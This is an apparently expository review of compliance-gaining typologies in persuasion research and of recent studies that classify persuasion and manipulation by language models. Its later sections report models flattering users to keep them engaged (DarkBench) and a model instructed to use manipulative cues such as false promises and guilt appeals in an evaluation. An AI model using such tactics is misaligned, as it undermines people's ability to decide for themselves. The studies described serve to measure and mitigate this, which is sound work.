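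## Defences of the lists and proposed replacements

Kellermann and Cole's criticisms, that the lists overlap and have gaps, are most serious when a list is used to classify existing messages. A list can also be used to generate new messages from its categories. Boster admitted that the sixteen strategies of 1967 were not truly exclusive, but he considered their ability to generate messages beyond question, citing researchers who had found a message for every strategy in each of eleven new situations.

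Overlap between categories does little harm when the aim is to generate messages. Suppose a charity trainer uses the 1967 list to find ways for volunteers to ask shopkeepers for raffle prizes. From *positive esteem* she might get "Your customers will think well of you", and from *debt*, "We sent you forty customers at Christmas." A coder might say that the first message also counts as *positive expertise*, but the trainer can use it without knowing where it belongs, and she loses only a little time if two categories lead her to the same message.

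Gaps are a bigger problem, because nothing on the 1967 list would prompt her to suggest simply asking. Boster's test was also rather lenient, because the researchers were trying to fill every category and a determined writer can produce a threat for almost any situation. A harder test would give half of a group of volunteers the list and the other half a blank page, then compare the variety of their messages.

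The defence doesn't fully cover the questionnaires either. To use a promise score, researchers must assume that the four messages behind it are promises and nothing else, so the overlaps matter here too. The labels do carry some information. In 1977 they accounted for about half of the variance in the messages' average ratings, so critics of the lists had to offer a replacement that accounted for more.

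### From strategies to features

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, proposed a replacement in a short article directly after Kellermann and Cole's in the same 1994 issue. He suggested moving from strategies to message features, which are properties that a message has to some degree. An estate agent doesn't have to decide whether a house is "big", "cheap" or "modern", because she can record its floor area, price and age. Similarly, a coder could record how openly a message makes its request and how many reasons it gives, without deciding whether it is a *direct request* or an *explanation*.

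Coding messages by their features removes the requirement that categories be mutually exclusive, because a message can have several features at once. A coder can record that the student's email about the stolen laptop is open about what it asks for, apologetic, untrue and the third of its kind.

In their 1981 paper, *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies*, Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin had already considered which properties might distinguish the types of strategy in people's messages. They developed this into a model with Georgacarakos in 1982.

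The definitions of the fourteen strategies show how a few properties could distinguish them. *Direct request* and *hinting* differ in whether the persuader says openly what they want. *Promise* and *allurement* both offer something good, but the persuader controls it only in a promise. Similarly, *threat* and *warning* both point to something bad, but the persuader controls it only in a threat. *Threat* and *aversive stimulation* differ in whether the punishment has already started. A few properties can therefore replace a longer list of names, but researchers still need a set of strategies to apply them to. O'Keefe proposed describing the messages directly instead.

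Later work by the communication researcher James Dillard and others often used three features. *Explicitness* is how openly a message shows what the persuader wants, *dominance* is how much power over the target the persuader expresses, and *argument* is how far the message gives reasons. They can vary separately, as when somebody wants a colleague to cover a shift:

| Message | Explicitness | Dominance | Argument |
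|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday's going to be difficult." | Low | Low | Low |
| "You're doing Friday." | High | High | Low |
| "Could you do Friday? My daughter's in a play." | High | Low | Moderate |

Knowing a message's features doesn't automatically make people's reactions easy to predict. Dillard (1996), in *Influence, Appraisals, and Emotions in Close Relationships*, studied how a message's form affects the target's judgements of what the situation means for them (appraisals). Appraisals were strongly linked to emotions, but the message's form affected appraisals less strongly, and in a more complicated way, than he had expected.

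A compromise is to keep a list but also describe its entries by their features. In a study by Muir and colleagues, 164 participants rated the persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless, and the manipulative or coercive ones as overt and harmful. Some techniques fitted both groups. The covertness ratings were the opposite of what one would expect if manipulation were hidden influence, and the technique names alone wouldn't have revealed this.

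### A threat and a warning

Suppose a manager tells an employee, "If you're late again, I'll fire you." Another manager says, "If you're late again, head office will fire you." On Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list, the first is a *threat* and the second a *warning*. A description by features might look like this:

| Feature | "I'll fire you" | "Head office will fire you" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | High | High |
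| Dominance | High | Lower, as the manager claims no power to fire |
| Argument | One reason, the risk to the job | One reason, the risk to the job |
| Consequence | Bad and severe | Bad and severe |
| Who controls it | The manager | Head office |

The table shows how little the two messages differ, which the labels alone do not. It can also describe cases in between. If a manager says, "I'll have to report you, and head office will fire you," a coder using the list has to choose one label, but a coder using features can record that the manager and head office share control over the consequence. Recording how severe the consequence is would also distinguish Boster's threat about dinner from his threat about divorce.

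Features also allow cleaner experiments. A researcher who compares an arbitrary threat with an arbitrary warning can't tell whether a difference in compliance comes from who controls the punishment, how severe it is or how rudely the speaker puts it. Most of these factors are the same in the two messages above.

However, describing a message only by its features can leave out the fact that it is a threat. "Be here at nine, because I'm in charge" is an order and "If you're late again, I'll fire you" is a threat, but both are explicit and dominant and give one reason. Someone who recorded only explicitness, dominance and argument would see them as similar.

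Adding more features solves this only if researchers report how the features combine. A threat, for example, needs a bad consequence that the persuader controls. In a set of 100 messages that each mention one consequence, the consequence might be bad in 50 and under the persuader's control in 50. The set could then contain anywhere from no threats, if the two groups don't overlap, to 50, if they are the same messages. A reader who sees only the total for each feature can't tell how many threats there are.

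Coding by features also takes more work. The table lists five features, so a hundred messages would require 500 judgements instead of 100. Coders may also disagree about dominance as much as they disagreed about strategies.

### Features and effects

A researcher who switches to message features still has to define them. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argued that definitions should refer to what is in the message, not to how people respond to it. For example, if one message has more words than another, it is longer even if readers don't notice.

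Many researchers define a strong fear appeal as a message that arouses more fear than a weak one, so they have to ask the audience how frightened they were before they know which message is which. The claim that strong fear appeals frighten people more is then true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. The claim that strong fear appeals persuade people could still turn out false, but it now means only that messages which frighten people also tend to persuade them. It doesn't identify what in the message frightened them. Someone writing a leaflet about smoking would learn that it should be scary, but not whether to use a photograph, a statistic or a story.

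The same problem affects research on vivid messages, where some researchers count a message as vivid only if people perceive it that way. O'Keefe also found it in the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that argument quality matters more when people think hard about a message. Researchers who follow the model's procedure first have one group rate how persuasive each argument in a pool is. They build some messages from the high-rated arguments and others from the low-rated ones, and a second group reports what it thinks while reading them. The messages that produce mostly favourable thoughts count as strong.

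Using those messages to show that strong arguments persuade careful readers is nearly circular, because "strong" is defined by persuasive effect. Supporters of the model can partly answer this objection, since they use the arguments to measure how hard people are thinking. Only people who are thinking hard react very differently to the two kinds of message, so a larger difference indicates more thought. An effect-based definition seems harmless for that purpose. O'Keefe replied, again correctly, that it still doesn't help anyone understand what makes an argument strong.

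His remedy is to define the messages by their content and measure fear separately, as a possible link between the message and its result. A researcher could then ask whether the photograph raises fear, whether frightened people are more likely to quit smoking, and whether fear explains any effect of the photograph on quitting. Researchers often had the data to do this but didn't use it. In studies of guilt appeals, they commonly measured how guilty people felt, but only to confirm that the "high-guilt" message had produced more guilt. They didn't report whether the people who felt guiltier were more persuaded.

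O'Keefe found the same habit in research on protection motivation theory, which concerns how perceptions of danger lead people to protect themselves. One review gathered 40 to 56 cases on how each kind of message affected persuasion, while another had only 10 to 25 on how each perception was related to persuasion.

Most of the sixteen strategies of 1967 pass O'Keefe's test fairly well, since a father can offer his son a bigger allowance whether or not the boy wants it. Falbo's *thought manipulation* fails the test because the target has to end up believing the idea was their own, so an attempt that the target sees through doesn't count. A study that applied this definition strictly would include only attempts that planted the idea, and would therefore find that the strategy always plants it.

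It is often hard to keep responses out of a definition altogether. "Nice car. It would be a shame if something happened to it" contains no request and doesn't mention anyone doing anything. A coder who sticks to the words will miss the threat, because recognising it requires her to rely on her own response as a listener. *Dominance* presents the same difficulty, since the same sentence may sound bossy to one coder and friendly to another. O'Keefe conceded that features and responses are hard to separate, giving "meaning" as an example of a problematic property, but he thought even a rough distinction could greatly improve research.

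### Goals instead of strategies

From the mid-1980s, other researchers increasingly asked what persuaders were trying to achieve, and treated their messages as a result of those goals. Feng (2014), in *A Critical Review of the Primary/Secondary Goal Framework*, traces this work to complaints that studies of compliance gaining had no theory to explain why people said what they did.

Dillard and two colleagues distinguished two kinds of goals in 1989. The *primary goal* is what gets the persuader to speak and what the conversation is about, such as borrowing a friend's van. *Secondary goals* limit how the persuader goes about it. The three researchers found five kinds:

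- identity goals, or living up to one's own standards
- interaction goals, or behaving appropriately so that nobody looks bad
- relational resource goals, or keeping the relationship in good shape
- personal resource goals, or not spending too much time, effort or money
- arousal management goals, or not getting too anxious

In their three studies, every kind except personal resource goals made its own contribution to how people went about influencing someone.

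Dillard built the distinction into what he later called goals-plans-action theory. A person first weighs the primary goal, which pushes them to speak, against the secondary goals, which mostly hold them back. If she needs the van badly and isn't worried about imposing, she decides to ask and then works out how. If she is much more worried about the friendship, she says nothing. If the two concerns are about equal, she looks for a way to ask that won't cause trouble, and asks only if she finds one. After she asks, she watches how her friend reacts and weighs her goals again.

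A good deal of evidence links goals to messages. In a 1998 study that Feng describes, Wilson and colleagues gave 303 students scenarios in which they had to ask a favour, give advice or get someone to meet an obligation. The students wrote what they would say, and coders rated the messages for reasons, approval and pressure. Students who asked a favour or gave advice worried more about how they would look than students who enforced an obligation, because asking for help can seem lazy and giving advice can seem nosy. They also gave more reasons and expressed more approval. A later study of 535 students in the United States and Japan found that the effects of goal type had the same direction in both countries but differed in strength.

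Schrader and Dillard (1998) covered more goals in *Goal structures and interpersonal influence*. They asked 714 people to judge how important various goals were in one of fifteen kinds of episode, each defined by what the persuader wanted (the primary goal). Different primary goals were accompanied by different sets of secondary goals.

Kellermann also turned to goals, ten years after she and Cole criticised the lists. In *A Goal-Directed Approach to Gaining Compliance*, Kellermann (2004) investigated how face threats constrain what people do to gain compliance. A face threat is a risk to the image someone wants others to have of them, or to their freedom from being imposed on. She treats specific face threats as part of the goals themselves. On this view, asking for a favour inherently carries certain face threats, which help to explain why people ask for favours and enforce obligations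 in different ways.

It is less clear that the goals cause the differences. In the scenarios Wilson and colleagues used, a student enforcing an obligation was dealing with someone who had already failed to do something. That failure alone might explain why the student gave fewer reasons and less approval.

Experiments that assign people a goal can help separate the two, but their results are weaker. Samp and Solomon (1999), in *Communicative responses to problematic events in close relationships II*, asked 286 students to recall how they had talked to a friend or partner after something went wrong. Students who had wanted to keep the relationship going talked more about the relationship and less about themselves, while those who had wanted to accept the blame did the opposite. In a second study, the researchers gave 145 people a goal and had them leave a message on an answering machine. According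 to Feng, the only earlier link to appear again was that people who were accepting the blame talked more about themselves.

*Interpersonal influence attempts*, a University of Illinois dissertation, also assigned goals in advance and found little relationship between those goals and the messages people produced. The style of a message depended mainly on the speaker's role in moving the conversation forward.

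Perhaps assigned goals are weak because nobody really cares about them. People who recall a conversation may also infer their goal from what they remember saying, which would make the link between the two look stronger than it was.

Goals can also change within a conversation. Feng cites a study in which people watched a video of their own eight-minute conversation and rated the importance of their secondary goals every 30 seconds. The ratings shifted significantly in 30 percent of the intervals, or about five times per conversation. A researcher who records one set of goals for the whole conversation will miss these changes.

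Gregory Shepherd criticized the theory because people often rate a secondary goal as more important than the primary one, and he asked why researchers should still call the less important goal primary. Wilson later answered that "primary" refers to what the conversation is about at that moment, not to what matters most. When two friends are deciding which film to see, for example, choosing the film is the primary goal, even if both care more about staying friends.

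Shepherd also objected that goals arise during conversations at least as much as they precede them. Dillard and Schrader saw promise in this idea and argued that their theory allows for it, since persuaders reassess their goals as the other person responds. But a theory that lets goals change at any moment is harder to disprove, because a researcher can explain almost any message by attributing it to a goal the speaker had at that moment.

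### Choosing the features and the goals

Neither proposal avoids the lists' problem of completeness. Studies have used different sets of features. Dillard and his colleagues measured directness, positivity and logic in 1989, Wilson and colleagues coded reasons, approval and pressure, and Samp and Solomon looked at what a message focused on and how elaborate it was. Logic, reasons and *argument* may well be three names for one feature, just as the older lists had several names for one strategy. But such overlap is easier to check with features, because researchers can score the same messages for all three and see whether the scores correlate.

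A missing feature also causes a different problem from a missing strategy. When a list has no category for plain requests, coders have nowhere to put them. Coders can still describe every message when a set lacks a feature, but some messages will look more alike than they are, as the order to be in at nine and the threat to fire did. Researchers can test whether the omission matters by comparing how employees respond to those two messages. If the responses differ, the set needs another feature. If they don't, the set may be good enough for predicting those responses, though someone who wanted to know which message was legal might still need the distinction.

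The choice of features depends on what researchers want to explain, and they can compare one choice with another. A researcher could score the 64 messages from 1977 for severity, explicitness and a few other features, then see whether these explain more of the variance in the ratings than the strategy labels did. She would have to use only a few features, since enough of them could fit any 64 ratings perfectly, and she should check the result on new messages. If five features did no better than the sixteen labels, the case for replacing the labels in that kind of study would be much weaker.

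Goals are harder to choose, because a list of primary goals is another typology. Dillard (1989), in *Types of influence goals in personal relationships*, asked people to recall what they had wanted when they tried to influence someone close to them, and used cluster analysis to sort the answers into six types:

- giving advice about lifestyle
- giving advice about health
- gaining assistance
- sharing an activity
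- changing a political stance
- changing a relationship

These types are divided on more than one basis, much as the 1967 strategies were. The first two differ in topic, while gaining assistance and giving advice differ in what the persuader wants from the other person. A woman who persuades her husband to take up running with her, partly to protect his heart, is both sharing an activity and giving advice about health. Secondary goals don't have this problem because they work like features, in that a person can have all five at once and researchers rate how important each one is.

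The number of primary goals also varies between studies. Dillard's 1989 study had six types, goals-plans-action theory later had seven, and the fifteen in Schrader and Dillard's study fell into four broader groups. Research in new settings adds others. A study of students who disputed their grades began with three primary goals from earlier research: getting a better grade, learning how to improve, and venting anger at the teacher. The students' answers revealed a fourth, convincing the teacher that one is a good student, which 12 percent of the 269 students gave as their main goal, more than chose learning or venting.

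Feng notes that different typologies of influence goals overlap considerably, and takes this as a sign that people share an understanding of the common goals. The agreement is encouraging, but most participants in this research were undergraduates, who have more experience of borrowing things from friends than of persuading people as parents or landlords.

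## AI persuasion and manipulation lists built the same way

Many researchers who study persuasion and manipulation by AI systems still work from lists of named strategies. They usually collect techniques from earlier research, merge similar ones and define each. People or language models then apply the labels to messages. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions, so a researcher can give it a definition of *threat* and ask whether a sentence fits.

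This lets a researcher apply a long list to thousands of messages with little effort, but it doesn't make the categories any easier to tell apart.

### Ten strategies for a charity appeal

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, studied how people persuade each other as a first step toward building a program that could persuade people to do good things. They collected 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of online workers, in which one worker tried to get the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Unlike the students of 1967, these persuaders were actually trying to get someone to comply. But the researchers had given them tips on strategies, with example sentences, so the conversations don't show what they would have said unprompted.

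The list of ten strategies came partly from theories of persuasion and partly from reading ten of the conversations:

- seven appeals: *logical appeal*, *emotion appeal*, *credibility appeal*, *foot-in-the-door*, *self-modeling* (saying that one will donate too), *personal story* and *donation information*
- three kinds of question, about the charity, the task and the target's own experience

A plain request to donate counts as "non-persuasive", so it isn't among the ten. It was missing from the 1967 list too.

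Four coders practised on the ten conversations, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. On five more conversations they reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 for every category. This statistic is similar to kappa but works for more than two coders. They then divided the remaining conversations among themselves and labelled 300 in all.

The high figure shows that the four coders had come to share an understanding of the categories, but an outsider might not guess what it was. *Foot-in-the-door* means making a small request first and a larger one later, yet one published example only points out that a dollar a day can feed a child for a month. An example of *logical appeal* tells the target to feel proud of the decision, which would be *positive self-feeling* on the 1967 list.

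The categories are also defined by different kinds of features. *Emotion appeal* is defined by what the persuader appeals to, *personal story* by the form of the message, and *foot-in-the-door* by the order of requests. Xuewei Wang and colleagues recognised that a sentence could belong to several categories, but they trained their program to predict only the most salient one. It classified 74.8 percent of sentences correctly. Its mistakes included confusing *personal story* with *emotion appeal*, and confusing *foot-in-the-door* with *logical appeal* when a persuader mentioned how much good a small sum could do.

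### Eight strategies, and a new use for them

Chen and Yang (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, wanted a list that would work in any setting, so they merged categories from earlier computational studies into eight: *commitment*, *emotion*, *politeness*, *reciprocity*, *scarcity*, *credibility*, *evidence* and *impact*. A table links these to 28 entries in earlier work, including three of the ten charity strategies. *Self-modeling* became part of *commitment*, and *logical appeal* part of *impact*. *Ethos*, the traditional name for an appeal to the speaker's character, is under *emotion* but seems to belong under *credibility*.

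They tried the list on written requests from Kiva, where people try to persuade others to make interest-free loans, and from two Reddit forums, where people ask for ordinary loans or free pizza. Four coders labelled the same 400 sentences, with an average kappa of 0.538 for the interest-free loans, 0.613 for the pizzas and 0.623 for the ordinary loans.

Some of the published examples show why the coders disagreed. A message saying that a loan expires today and still needs $650 is labeled *scarcity*, while one saying that a loan has $225 to go is labeled *evidence*. A message saying that someone hasn't eaten for two days is also labeled *scarcity*, though many coders would surely call it *emotion*, and it could count as *evidence* because it states a concrete fact.

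The list was also less general than its makers had hoped. In each of the three sets of requests, some strategies were so rare that Chen and Yang moved them to an "other" category. Only *evidence*, *impact* and *politeness* kept their own category in all three.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the same eight strategies. In its experiments, one language model tried to shift another model's opinion of a controversial claim. Language models then identified the top three strategies in the messages. *Evidence*, *credibility* and *impact* were the most common for both small and large models, so Cheng and You suggested that the models relied mainly on information.

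This may well be true, but the list makes other results unlikely. Its categories came from requests for money or food. A model arguing about public policy has little reason to promise repayment or describe missed meals, so it will rarely use *reciprocity* or *scarcity*. The list also has no category for rebutting an objection, which people do constantly in debates. The kappas from 2021 don't settle whether the list suits policy arguments, because they measure how well four people agreed about a different kind of message.

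### Forty-one strategies and three models

Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, returned to the charity conversations with a much longer list of strategies. They combined Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen strategies and Cialdini's principles of influence with techniques from research on fear appeals, framing and emotional manipulation, which gave them 45 candidates. In a trial run, several were hard to tell apart, such as appeals to morality and appeals to values. After merging and refining, they had 41 strategies in eleven categories, plus nine labels for conversation management, such as greetings.

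Reducing the list from 45 entries to 41 left a good deal of overlap. The final list still has both *moral appeal* and *appeal to values*, and both *rational appeal* and *logical appeal*. It also has four neighbouring entries called *emotional appeal*, *empathy appeal*, *sympathy appeal* and *emotional manipulation*.

Some of the overlap dates from 1967, when Marwell and Schmitt used students' ratings of the strategies to sort them into statistical groups, called factors. These included *rewarding activity*, *punishing activity* and the activation of personal and impersonal commitments. The new list treats these four as strategies alongside *promise*, *threat* and *debt*, so any promise of a reward could be either *promise* or *rewarding activity*. The main model in the study used *rewarding activity* 71 times and never used *promise*. It also never used *punishing activity*, *activation of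 impersonal commitment*, *overloading* or *confusion induction*.

A category can be empty even if people used the strategy, because the same message can fit several categories. "I will match your donation" sounds rather like a promise, but it was an example of *self-modeling* in 2019 and would presumably be *commitment* on the list of eight. Petrova and colleagues give an almost identical message as an example of *reciprocity*.

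Three language models labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns: Qwen3:30b from Alibaba, Mistral-Small-3.2 from Mistral AI and Phi-4 from Microsoft. A turn is everything a person types before the other replies. Each model received the definitions and up to five previous turns, chose a category, and then chose one strategy within it as the label for the whole turn. One label per turn leaves a lot out, because about half of the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings. The 2019 team had labelled single sentences for this reason.

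The models agreed less as the choice became finer:

| What the models had to decide | Kappa between pairs of models | Turns on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or conversation management | 0.66 to 0.75 | Not reported |
| Which category | 0.44 to 0.62 | 47.5% |
| Which strategy | 0.38 to 0.54 | 34.1% |

These agreement figures cover every turn, including the 44 percent that the main model, Qwen, classified as conversation management. Conversation management, such as a greeting, is presumably easier to recognise than an appeal to values, so agreement on the persuasive turns alone may be lower.

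Petrova and colleagues also compared Qwen's labels with human judgements. An expert who reviewed 100 of the labels accepted 84, but it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently. Most of the 16 rejected labels involved similar categories, such as *moral appeal* and *self-feeling appeal*. The researchers also compared Qwen's labels with the human labels from 2019, but the two lists were so different that they first had to reduce both to three broad groups. This comparison gave a kappa of 0.507.

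### How little the categories predict

Targets donated in 53.6 percent of the conversations. Petrova and colleagues tested whether the categories a persuader used could predict which targets these were. They measured the improvement with McFadden's pseudo R²:

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(base rate)

L is the probability that a set of predictions assigns to what happened. The base rate is a 53.6 percent chance of a donation for everybody, and the model adjusts this for the categories used in each conversation. A pseudo R² of 0 means the adjustment does not improve the predictions, and 1 means the predictions are perfect.

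The result with Qwen's labels was 0.015. Given one target who donated and one who didn't, the model would correctly identify the donor about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The labels from the other two models gave 0.011 and 0.016, so the weak result doesn't depend on which model did the labelling.

Adding how positive and how interested the target sounded raised the figure to 0.082, which is still low. It also isn't very surprising that people who sound keen to donate are more likely to do so.

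The choice of strategy may still matter despite the weak result. The average conversation contained between four and five strategies, and the researchers recorded only whether each category appeared, so a persuader who mentioned morality once counted the same as one who talked of nothing else. Labelling mistakes also tend to hide real differences. But the result of 0.015 suggests that a list of the categories used is a poor predictor of compliance.

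### Guilt and donations

Individual strategies gave a few clearer results. Petrova and colleagues tested the 22 strategies that appeared in at least 20 conversations and corrected for the number of tests. When persuaders used *reciprocity*, 72.2 percent of targets donated, compared with 52.2 percent when they didn't. Donations were higher with reciprocity under all three models' labels, but under Mistral's the difference was small and not statistically significant.

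*Guilt induction* was the only strategy associated with significantly fewer donations. In the 104 conversations where Qwen identified it, 32.7 percent of targets donated, compared with 56.0 percent in the rest. The gap was about 23 percentage points with every model's labels.

The models' disagreement about which conversations contained guilt weakens this confirmation. Mistral flagged guilt in 35 conversations and Phi-4 in 36, but all three models agreed on only 16, or 14 percent of the conversations that at least one flagged. Yet donation rates were low both in the 16 conversations that all three flagged (37.5 percent) and in the 63 that only Qwen flagged (30.2 percent).

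Even mild guilt may put people off, or the models may have been partly detecting something else, such as a conversation that was going badly. Their input included the previous turns, so a remark that would seem harmless at the start may have looked like a guilt trip after the target had refused twice.

A persuader may also turn to guilt because the target is refusing. Imagine a persuader who asks politely, hears "I need the money for rent", and replies, "So you don't care about these children?" If the target gives nothing, the guilt trip is in the record of a failed attempt, but the attempt was already failing. The timing of the first guilt-inducing turn fits this explanation:

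| First use of guilt | Conversations | Targets who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

Only the late group differed significantly from the conversations without guilt. In the early group, 17 people donated, about four fewer than expected without guilt, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

Petrova and colleagues tried to control for the target's attitude by including how positive and interested the target sounded. Guilt trips were still associated with lower odds of donating. But these measures are averaged over the whole conversation, so they mix the target's attitude before the guilt trip with their reaction to it. They can't show whether the guilt trip put off people who would otherwise have donated.

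Using three models doesn't solve this problem, because all of them labelled the same conversations, with the same refusals in the same places. A better test would randomly assign persuaders to use guilt or avoid it. Petrova and colleagues studied existing conversations instead. Until someone runs that test, the finding is a good reason to suspect that guilt backfires, but not enough to conclude that it does.

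The donation amounts are even harder to interpret. Xuewei Wang and colleagues reported an average donation of $0.35, while Petrova and colleagues reported $2.17 for the same 1,017 conversations. Both teams counted the same number of donors, so whether a target donated is the safer measure.

### Fifteen strategies for a robot

Other researchers have used a list to write messages for a machine instead of labelling messages that already exist. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, wanted a cleaning robot to be able to get people out of its way. They drew on research into negotiation, persuasion, politeness and learning, and grouped fifteen strategies by how they expected people to feel about them:

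- positive, such as asking nicely, apologising or joking
- neutral, such as explaining why the robot needs to clean
- negative, such as commands, threats and repeating a demand three times

In two online experiments, people watched short videos of robots and imagined that a robot wanted to clean where they were busy. The first was set at a train station, with 61 participants, and the second in a kitchen, with 93. Positive and neutral strategies were both more acceptable and more effective than negative ones, which the researchers had expected to be unpopular but effective. Some negative strategies, notably threats and commands, also caused fear and reactance, the urge to resist when somebody seems to be restricting one's freedom.

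The finding about acceptability nearly follows from how the groups were made, since the researchers had sorted the strategies by how pleasant they expected each to be. The finding about effectiveness doesn't follow from the grouping, and it went against their prediction. But the participants only said what they would do, much like the students of 1967, and a robot in a video is easy to defy.

Each strategy also had just one wording per setting, so the results may depend on that wording. At the station, the robot threatened to call security, but in the kitchen it threatened to go on strike, which many people would probably take as a joke. The station's *humorous* message offered good weather tomorrow in return for moving, so it was also a promise, though not a believable one.

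In the kitchen study's "no strategy" condition, the robot said it would like to continue vacuuming, and in the *annoyance* condition it said the same sentence three times. These two messages differed only in repetition, so a difference in people's reactions would be easy to explain, but most pairs of strategies differed in several ways at once.

Babel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that took ten strategies, including *threat* and *direct request*, straight from compliance-gaining research. Two small humanoid robots used them on 200 people playing a guessing game. The strategies didn't differ in persuasiveness, although people rated the threat worst.

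### Lists of manipulation techniques

A list of manipulation techniques also has to separate manipulation from acceptable persuasion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the target's ability to decide for themselves.

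They then mapped the psychological mechanisms through which AI might persuade people harmfully, and described the set as "not comprehensive". They also acknowledged that the line is hard to draw in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise while also shaming the client about their body. A coder who had to put the whole conversation on one side of the line would fail to record either the evidence or the shaming.

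The definition of manipulation also refers to the message's likely effect on the target. O'Keefe's objection to defining messages by people's responses applies here, although the word "likely" weakens it a little, because an attempt can count as manipulation even if the target sees through it.

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven manipulation techniques, including *accusation* and *shaming or belittlement*, and five vulnerabilities that manipulators target. The researchers built the list to train programs to detect manipulation between people. They drew on George Simon's work on psychological manipulation and refined the list with help from a psychological expert and their coders.

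They applied it to 4,000 conversations from film scripts, each coded by three students. The coders first decided whether a conversation contained manipulation, and then chose up to three techniques. Agreement on whether manipulation was present was 0.596 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. The researchers called this moderate and attributed it to the subjectivity of the task.

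That figure doesn't show how well the coders could tell the eleven techniques apart. The final labels give a rough indication, because a conversation got a technique label only if two of the three coders chose the same one. A majority of coders judged about 70 percent of the conversations manipulative, but only 53.9 percent got a technique label. So for nearly a quarter of the manipulative conversations, no two coders agreed on a technique. In the labeled conversations, accusation often appeared with shaming, which makes sense because accusing people is a common way to shame them.

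The way Yuxin Wang and colleagues chose the conversations also makes it hard to tell whether eleven techniques are enough. Manipulation is fairly rare in film dialogue, so they searched for 175 phrases that people associate with it. They also used a classifier trained on conversations that GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, had flagged and the researchers had checked. These methods efficiently find familiar manipulation, but both could easily have missed a manipulator who used none of the usual phrases.

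Later projects changed the conversations more than the categories. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduced MultiManip, a collection of conversations from reality shows that can involve several people. Its techniques come from the philosopher Anne Barnhill's work and align with the earlier list. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) presented 5,000 conversations from online videos. It used the 2024 definition of manipulation almost word for word: using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit.

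This definition is very broad. A job applicant who describes her experience is trying to change the interviewer's perception for her own benefit, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Coders therefore have to rely on their own sense of what is unfair, and their judgments will differ.

This project and the 2024 one also offer a stricter set of only the conversations on which all the coders agreed. In 2024, that set contained 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations. Such a set is useful for training, but testing a program on it leaves out the cases that people found difficult.

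Kran and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025) tests language models for dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users against their own interests. Its categories include sneaking, sycophancy and user retention. Sycophancy is a behavior and user retention is a possible company goal, so a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking fits both categories. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that their choice and definitions of the patterns may reflect their own perspectives.

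### Google DeepMind's eight cues

Google DeepMind turned its 2024 work into a test of an actual model. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, selected eight manipulative cues from the earlier paper after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Some of the cues resemble strategies from 1967:

| Cue | What the definition covers | Closest strategy from 1967 |
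|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have acted badly, or will if they do nothing | *Moral appeal* or *negative self-feeling* |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating or inventing dangers | *Negative expertise*, if the danger is overstated |
| False promises | Offering a good outcome that is very unlikely and out of one's control | *Promise* or *positive expertise*, if untrue |
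| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow another person's or group's norms | *Negative esteem*, in part |
| False urgency or scarcity | Stressing a limited time or supply | None |
| Othering and maligning | Blaming or running down an out-group | None |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining trust in other people or institutions | None |
| Doubt in perception | Undermining people's trust in their own judgement or memory | None |

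Several cues depend on facts outside the message. One argument in the study's materials is that cutting public broadcasting funds could close local stations and leave rural areas without emergency alerts. A model making this argument would be appealing to fear only if it exaggerated the danger, and nobody can tell that from the sentence alone. By contrast, the definition of *false urgency* doesn't require the urgency to be false, so "The sale ends tonight" fits even if the sale does end tonight.

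The cues can also overlap. A claim that newspapers are lying to protect rich foreigners both maligns a group and undermines trust in the media. Overlap matters less here than it did for the charity labels, because a reply could contain several cues and the researchers counted each one separately.

The study involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked about public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, which had a hidden goal in the study. Others read cards that favoured one side. In one version of the conversations, the model was instructed to use manipulative cues. In the other, it had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and it was told not to deceive people or make things up.

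A second language model, acting as a judge, looked for the cues in the public policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't.

The reliability of these percentages depends on the judge. It matched experts' labels 94.8 percent of the time on a set of clear examples, but matched people's labels only 57.3 percent of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with ordinary people.

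Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge interpreted the cues more consistently than laypeople did. They may be right, but 0.15 is only slightly better than chance. The hard cases aren't typical, since the set left out obvious negatives, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is probably between the two figures. The difference between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is large enough that the instructions almost certainly had an effect. The exact percentages are much less certain because they depend on how the judge classified borderline cases.

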